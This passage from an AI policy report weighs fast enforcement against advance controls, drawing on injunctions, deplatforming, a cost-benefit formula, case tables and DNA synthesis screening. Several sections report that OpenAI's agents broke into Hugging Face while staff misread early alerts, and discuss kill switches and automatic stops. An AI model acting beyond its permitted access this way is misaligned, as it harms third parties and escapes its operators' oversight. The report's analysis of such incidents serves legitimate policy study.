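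*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing. A special session would let the bills take effect immediately, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. He also wants "full incident reporting". SB 53's threshold stays where it was in July until the legislature acts.

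*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's basic approach, which is that a government can collect evidence before it regulates when nobody knows which rules will work. The report accepts that California must get enough information about serious incidents. That has to come first, because a law meant to gather evidence isn't working if it misses the most important incident of its first year.

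### Orders before a case is decided

Courts can order a party to stop an activity before trial. In the United States, a claimant can ask for a *preliminary injunction*, which lasts until the court decides the case. Claimants must normally show that they will probably win, that without the order they would suffer harm that money couldn't later repair, that the order would help them more than it would hurt the other side, and that it would serve the public interest. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* without hearing the other side first, usually for up to 14 days.

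Emergency court orders can come very fast. President Trump signed his first travel ban on the afternoon of 27 January 2017, and a judge in Brooklyn blocked deportations under it the following evening. But the lawyers in that case had a published order to challenge and a known defendant.

Cases about AI have taken longer to prepare. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that people were using stolen customer keys to make harmful pictures with its AI service. About five months later, in December, it sued ten people whose names it did not know, and the court let it seize a website they relied on. The Dutch order against Grok, also an interim measure, came 77 days after the count of images ended.

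California courts make such orders easier for the state to get. If the state will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the public interest outweighs the defendant's, unless the defendant shows it would suffer grave harm. Even so, no order against OpenAI had become public by 5 December, 19 days after California sued.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order interim measures against a large platform if it has an open case and initial evidence of a violation, and if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The power has worked best as a threat. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and gave TikTok two days to argue against a suspension. TikTok suspended the rewards on 24 April, so the Commission never had to issue the order. The Commission has had the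 same power over X since it opened the Grok case in January 2026, but it has announced no interim measures.

The AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may discuss the problem with the developer first, and it can fine a developer that refuses to comply. The test is loose, which should help in an emergency, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision. No use of the power has become public in its first four months. A recall also can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

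Some other authorities have moved faster. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that European law didn't apply to it, and on 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The US government sent its letter about Fable 5 three days after the model's release, and Anthropic switched the model off the day the letter came. In both cases the authority knew whom to contact and didn't have to persuade a judge first. Acting without a judge was also dangerous, because nobody independent checked the decision before it took effect.

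Newsom's advisers also want California to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Like SB 1047's shutdown rule, this power would have done little in July, because OpenAI hadn't realised what its agents were doing. It would make more sense in a case like Grok's, where the company could see the images on its own website and took more than a week to restrict them.

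### When companies cut each other off

Private companies often act first because they don't need anyone's permission. A cloud host or model provider can usually close an account under its own terms, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice and stopped hosting it on 10 January. Parler asked a court to restore the service, but the judge refused on 21 January. The site stayed offline until mid-February.

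Payment companies can pressure businesses that a regulator would struggle to reach. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people after pressure from its payment companies. Many people had used these models to make sexual pictures without consent. The ban made the models harder to find but couldn't delete the copies, and by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

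Quick decisions also hurt innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account, so he lost his email, contacts and phone number. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

He had little recourse, because American law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers. By contrast, a private claimant who gets a court injunction normally has to put up money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. EU law requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove content or close accounts, and larger platforms must also handle complaints. Those rules don't apply to a payment company that drops a customer.

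A short pause would cause fewer of these problems than a permanent closure. A cloud host could suspend an account that seemed to be being used to attack others, have a person review it within a few hours, and restore it if the alarm was false. This still depends on the company's willingness to act. A provider loses one customer when it closes a stranger's account, but it can lose much more by stopping its own product or experiment.

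### Which harms a faster response can catch

If a harm builds up at a steady rate over a window of length W, stopping it after time t prevents a share of

1 − t ÷ W

as long as t is shorter than W. Stopping a nine-day harm after two days prevents about 78 percent of it. If the harm lasts two days or less, the same response prevents nothing.

| Harm window | Example | Fast enough to prevent much of it | Too slow |
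|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Knight Capital's faulty trades, 45 minutes | An automatic limit already in place | Any report, regulator or court |
| About two days | The break-in at Hugging Face, 44 hours | The victim or the developer, if someone acts on an early alert | A 72-hour report that starts after the break-in |
| A week or more | Grok's images, at least nine days | An order within two or three days | A 15-day report, or the Dutch court's order |
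| Months or years | Trading programs that learn to collude | Most reports and court orders, once someone notices | A case that takes years to decide |

Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day for nine days. An order to stop that took effect after two days would have prevented about 1.4 million of them, if X had obeyed it. The images were public, so nobody needed a report from X before issuing an order, but nobody decided to issue one.

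At Hugging Face, the missing step was detection. A judge available at any hour couldn't have helped until somebody noticed the agents, but a report from OpenAI about the warning signs in May or June could have.

When a harm lasts only minutes, a report on it can only help prevent the next one. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks within about five weeks. That was quick by their standards, and soon enough to matter because the market had reopened the next morning and could crash again.

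## Which risks need controls in advance

Late enforcement left some of the harm untouched in nearly every case so far. An ex ante control is worth adding if it would remove enough of that remaining harm to justify its own cost. Five questions help to judge this:

- Would the threat of a penalty deter whoever might do it?
- Could somebody interrupt the act within its harm window?
- Could somebody undo the damage or compensate the victims?
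- How bad is the worst case?
- How often would the control work, and what would it cost, including its mistakes?

Shavell's factors for choosing between liability and regulation cover part of this, but they leave out the harm window.

### Putting numbers into the test

A simple formula combines the answers. A control is worth its yearly cost C when

e · N · L · (1 − d)(1 − i)(1 − r) > C

N is the number of harmful events expected in a year if nobody did anything about them, and L is the average loss from each. The threat of punishment deters a share d of the events. Interruption prevents a share i of the damage from the rest, and repair remedies a share r of what is left. The control would prevent a share e of the remaining harm. The formula is only an illustration, because it treats these factors as independent.

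Suppose a country is considering two controls. One would make websites check any post about a company takeover before publishing it, to stop fraudsters from inventing bids. The other would make suppliers of laboratory materials check their customers, to prevent a man-made epidemic.

| | Fake takeover bids | Man-made epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year (N) | 200 | 0.001 |
| Loss per event (L) | $500,000 | $1 trillion |
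| Share deterred (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Share interrupted (i) | 30% | 10% |
| Share repaired (r) | 50% | 0% |
| Harm left each year | $14 million | $720 million |
| Share the control prevents (e) | 50% | 30% |
| Value of the control | $7 million | $216 million |
| Cost of the control (C) | $12 million | $100 million |

The check on takeover posts isn't worth its cost, but the check on laboratory customers is. Changing one number could reverse either result. If most of the fraudsters moved abroad and deterrence fell from 60 to 10 percent, the check on posts would save almost $16 million and be worth its cost. If an epidemic were likely once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, the check on customers would save only about $22 million, less than it costs. That check breaks even if an epidemic is likely about once in 2,200 years, and nobody can estimate the chance of such an event that closely.

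The formula also compares the control only with taking no further action. In the first example, spending $5 million a year on faster warnings to investors might raise the share interrupted from 30 to 60 percent. That would cut the remaining harm from $14 million to $8 million, making the warnings a better bargain than the $12 million control.

Treating the factors as independent probably makes late enforcement look more effective than it is, because people who are easy to deter are often easy to catch as well. Suppose amateurs commit half of all attacks and professionals the other half. The threat of prison deters every amateur and no professional, and an alarm system would also stop every amateur and no professional. Each measure alone halves the harm, so the formula gives a quarter remaining when both are used. Half actually remains, because both measures stop the same attacks.

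An insurer's payment can fully compensate a victim, but society has still lost whatever the accident destroyed. A lawmaker who cares about the total loss should count damage as repaired only if somebody actually undoes it.

### The documented cases side by side

| Case | Harm window | Interruption time | Sanction time | Repairable? | Actor known and able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocalls | About 2 days, until the vote | Nobody stopped the calls | 8 months | Not the votes, though three voters won damages | Known, but said he wouldn't pay |
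| Slovak recording | About 2 days, until the vote | Nobody stopped it | None known | No | Unknown |
| Flash crash | About 20 minutes | About 13 minutes, for E-Mini trading | 6½ years | Partly, by cancelling trades | Sarao known, but unable to pay |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | About 45 minutes | 14 months | Hardly, because most trades stood | Known and able to pay |
| Grok's images | At least 9 days | About 9 days | 12 weeks, for the Dutch order | No | Known and able to pay |
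| Arup fraud | Up to a week | Nobody stopped the payments | Not known | Only if a bank freezes the money in time | Unknown |
| Hugging Face break-in | About 44 hours | About 58 hours | None after 147 days | The costs, but not the copied data | Known and able to pay |
| Espionage with Claude | Not published | 10 days after detection | None known after 14 months | No | Group named, but out of reach |
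| LLaMA leak | No clear end | Impossible once copies spread | None known | No | Unknown |

The table leaves out attacks that went unnoticed and most that were stopped early, so it may make enforcement look better or worse than it is.

Knight Capital is the clearest case for an automatic control. A larger fine would have added little deterrence, whereas a working limit on the firm's orders would have been inexpensive. The limit would have blocked trades by mistake only on the rare day when the firm meant to trade that much.

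The Slovak recording did worse than Knight on the first three questions. But the available controls were much worse than those for Knight, because removing a genuine recording by mistake is also harmful. Even when enforcement after the fact can't work at all, a ban may not be justified if it would be too inaccurate.

OpenAI could be identified and could pay damages, which would normally favour liability. But its staff misjudged the June alert, so an automatic stop would probably have worked better than the threat of a penalty. The research time lost to a stop seems a small loss compared with even a fairly mild break-in at another company.

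The case for controls in advance is less clear for Grok, because a fast order could have prevented most of the images. Blocking the requests inside the tool would have prevented more, with little burden on honest users. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so the value of guarding them depends on how dangerous the model is, and LLaMA wasn't very dangerous.

Enforcement after the fact is enough for some smaller frauds. Christopher Woolcott's invented bid for Touchstone Exploration did not fool anyone important, and investigators could find him through his trades. Checking every takeover document in advance would cost honest companies a lot to prevent a few schemes like his.

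### Biological attack

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the table doesn't include one. The risk of such an attack may still be the strongest case for controls in advance, because enforcement would probably fail at all three of its jobs. The worst version would be an attack with a disease that spreads from person to person.

Deterrence would be weak against someone who expected to die or didn't expect to be identified. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI took years to settle on its main suspect, a government scientist, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A government has more to lose from being found out, so better attribution might deter it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on attribution for this reason.

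Health officials would probably interrupt a deliberate outbreak late, because many diseases can spread before anyone notices them. If infections double every four days and doctors recognise the outbreak after four weeks, one infection will have become 128 by then. Officials could still slow the outbreak as they would a natural epidemic, but arresting the attacker wouldn't stop the disease from spreading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of biological threat.

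The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither an attacker who caused harm on that scale nor a developer whose model had helped could pay for it.

How much AI adds to this risk is less certain. In a 2025 test by the research group SecureBio and its partners, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. But answering questions is easier than doing the work. When the research organisation Active Site gave novices a series of laboratory tasks, those who could use AI models from mid-2025 did somewhat better on most individual tasks than those who had only the internet, but they were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series.

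Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about models in December 2026. Developers have mostly chosen to be cautious. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a weapon. This caution is reasonable for a harm that would be rare but very large, though it doesn't show how large the risk is.

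### Screening DNA orders

Turning a design on a computer into a living organism requires physical genetic material, which many laboratories order from companies that make DNA to order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step as the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical. The danger is older than today's AI. In 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly.

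During screening, software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the software flags an order, a person decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, such as vaccine research.

The big suppliers have screened DNA orders voluntarily for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the details in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check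 customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that the screening software hasn't authorised.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This solves part of the deterrence problem, because even a terrorist who doesn't care about penalties needs a university or DNA company to make a mistake, and those institutions do care.

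The policy came out 15 months late and takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, laboratories or individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a future president could rewrite the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close the gap, but neither has become law.

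In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to conduct screening, with penalties of up to 5 percent of yearly worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated rules on genetic modification. China has no national policy, though BGI, a large Chinese supplier, has promised to follow an industry standard.

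American buyers account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world market, so foreign suppliers that want their business have a reason to screen as well. Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

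### How accurate the screening is

AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, which could defeat software that searches for close matches. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools after their makers had updated them to deal with this. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two improved. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still thinks the field urgently needs other methods, because AI design tools will keep improving.

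The number of suppliers that screen matters as much as how accurately they do it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 proposed by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those shares are independent, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail about 72 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would go to one of those, so the targets also include keeping that information hard to find.

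In the formula, e would be lower than 72 percent. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports the reservations of three American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA, and that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but also to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to carry it out.

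Even so, the control probably passes the test. It affects a small part of research, most flagged customers can explain themselves, and an honest scientist who waits a few days for an order loses much less than an honest user permanently locked out of an AI model. In the invented example, a check that stopped only 14 percent of epidemics would still have been worth $100 million a year.

### Giving the worst case more weight

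That example is weak because nobody knows the chance of an epidemic. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles such risks badly because officials tend to ignore what they can't quantify. Kolt wants them to give more weight to the worst outcomes. He also argues for acting early, because prevention can be much cheaper than cleaning up and keeps later choices open, and because no payment can make up for some losses.

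The technology scholar David Collingridge explained why acting early is difficult. When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. To address this, Kolt proposes giving regulators better information, through measures such as mandatory audits and whistleblower protection, and letting them revise the rules often.

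Kolt rejects the strict *precautionary principle*, which puts safety ahead of everything else, because going without a useful technology also does harm. He prefers a version of *maximin*, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends maximin only in special cases, such as when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers.

Taken literally, maximin would reject a check that stops 30 percent of man-made epidemics. An epidemic could still happen, so the worst case would be the same as with no check, and the check would add a cost of $100 million. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes avoids this problem. If the chance of an epidemic were only one in 10,000 a year, officials would have to count its harm almost five times over before the check was worth its cost. Whether five is reasonable is a value judgement, but people can argue about it openly.

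Kolt also recommends several controls that don't fail for the same reason. If a filter on an AI model and a check on DNA orders each stopped 30 percent of attempts independently, together they would stop 51 percent. This approach fits biological attacks and the theft of a very dangerous model, but it's a poor fit for the soda ash articles and Grok because those harms were well within what ordinary analysis can handle.

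### Making society harder to harm

Most of the controls so far limit what an AI system can do or who can use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such limits will work less well over time because powerful models keep getting cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Limits also block useful work. The paper therefore recommends *adaptation* as well, which means changing the rest of society so that a given AI ability does less damage.

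Adaptation can happen at three stages. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage that follows. For an attack on a power grid, countries could agree to prosecute each other's hackers, operators could use AI to find and fix flaws, and hospitals could keep backup generators. For elections, the paper suggests rerunning the vote in extreme cases.

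These categories don't match the division between ex ante controls and ex post enforcement. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as avoidance, although the punishment itself comes later. A backup generator has to be in place before the attack. Adaptation lowers L or raises d, i and r in the formula, so it weakens the case for restricting the AI itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that restricting powerful AI to a few companies is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies' safeguards, which might fail. They would put most of the effort into *resilience*, or society's ability to cope with harm whatever its source.

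Several documented cases support safeguards that don't depend on restricting AI tools. A call-back to a known number could have stopped the Arup fraud without any restriction on deepfake software. Trading halts work whether a person or a program started the selling. Hugging Face could have cut the attack short by acting on its own alerts, and it would have had to do the same if the attackers had used a model that no regulator controlled.

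Relying on resilience is less convincing when the defence takes much longer than the attack. A new vaccine, for example, takes months even in an emergency. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could become permanent before society has adapted, and they recommend releasing models in stages to buy time. A temporary restriction can therefore be part of a resilience strategy.

Biological defence deserves funding anyway. Gronvall considers DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's uses in defence deserve at least as much attention as the threats it creates. If better preparation cut the loss from an epidemic from $1 trillion to $400 billion, the check on laboratory customers would be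 worth $86 million a year, slightly less than its cost. But that preparation would take years, and the check could start much sooner.

### Remedies that somebody has to prepare

Tran thinks that research on responsible AI has focused on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards. Nobody can predict every failure of a system that behaves differently in real use, so no control will prevent all harm. Victims need to know who will pay them, how much and how soon, but at present they often can't find out.

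The right remedy depends on how complicated the harm is and how quickly it needs a response. Private insurance suits simple harms with known victims, and some insurers are already testing policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. Sudden crises that cross borders are much harder to handle, because governments may act alone and get in each other's way. For these, Tran points to arrangements such as the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries share equipment and people after a disaster.

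The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly simple case for after-the-fact enforcement, with one main victim, a solvent company to claim against and costs that can be calculated. The Arup fraud would have been simple too if the money had stayed in one country's banks. Grok made it easy to harm people in every country at once, but each victim would have to work out which court could hear her claim and what it would award.

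Strict liability or a shared compensation fund could spare such victims from having to prove exactly who was careless. A fund could also help the survivors of a biological attack, though it would make up for only a small part of the damage. Lawmakers would have to create it beforehand, because once an epidemic started they would have to find the money while also paying for hospitals and vaccines.
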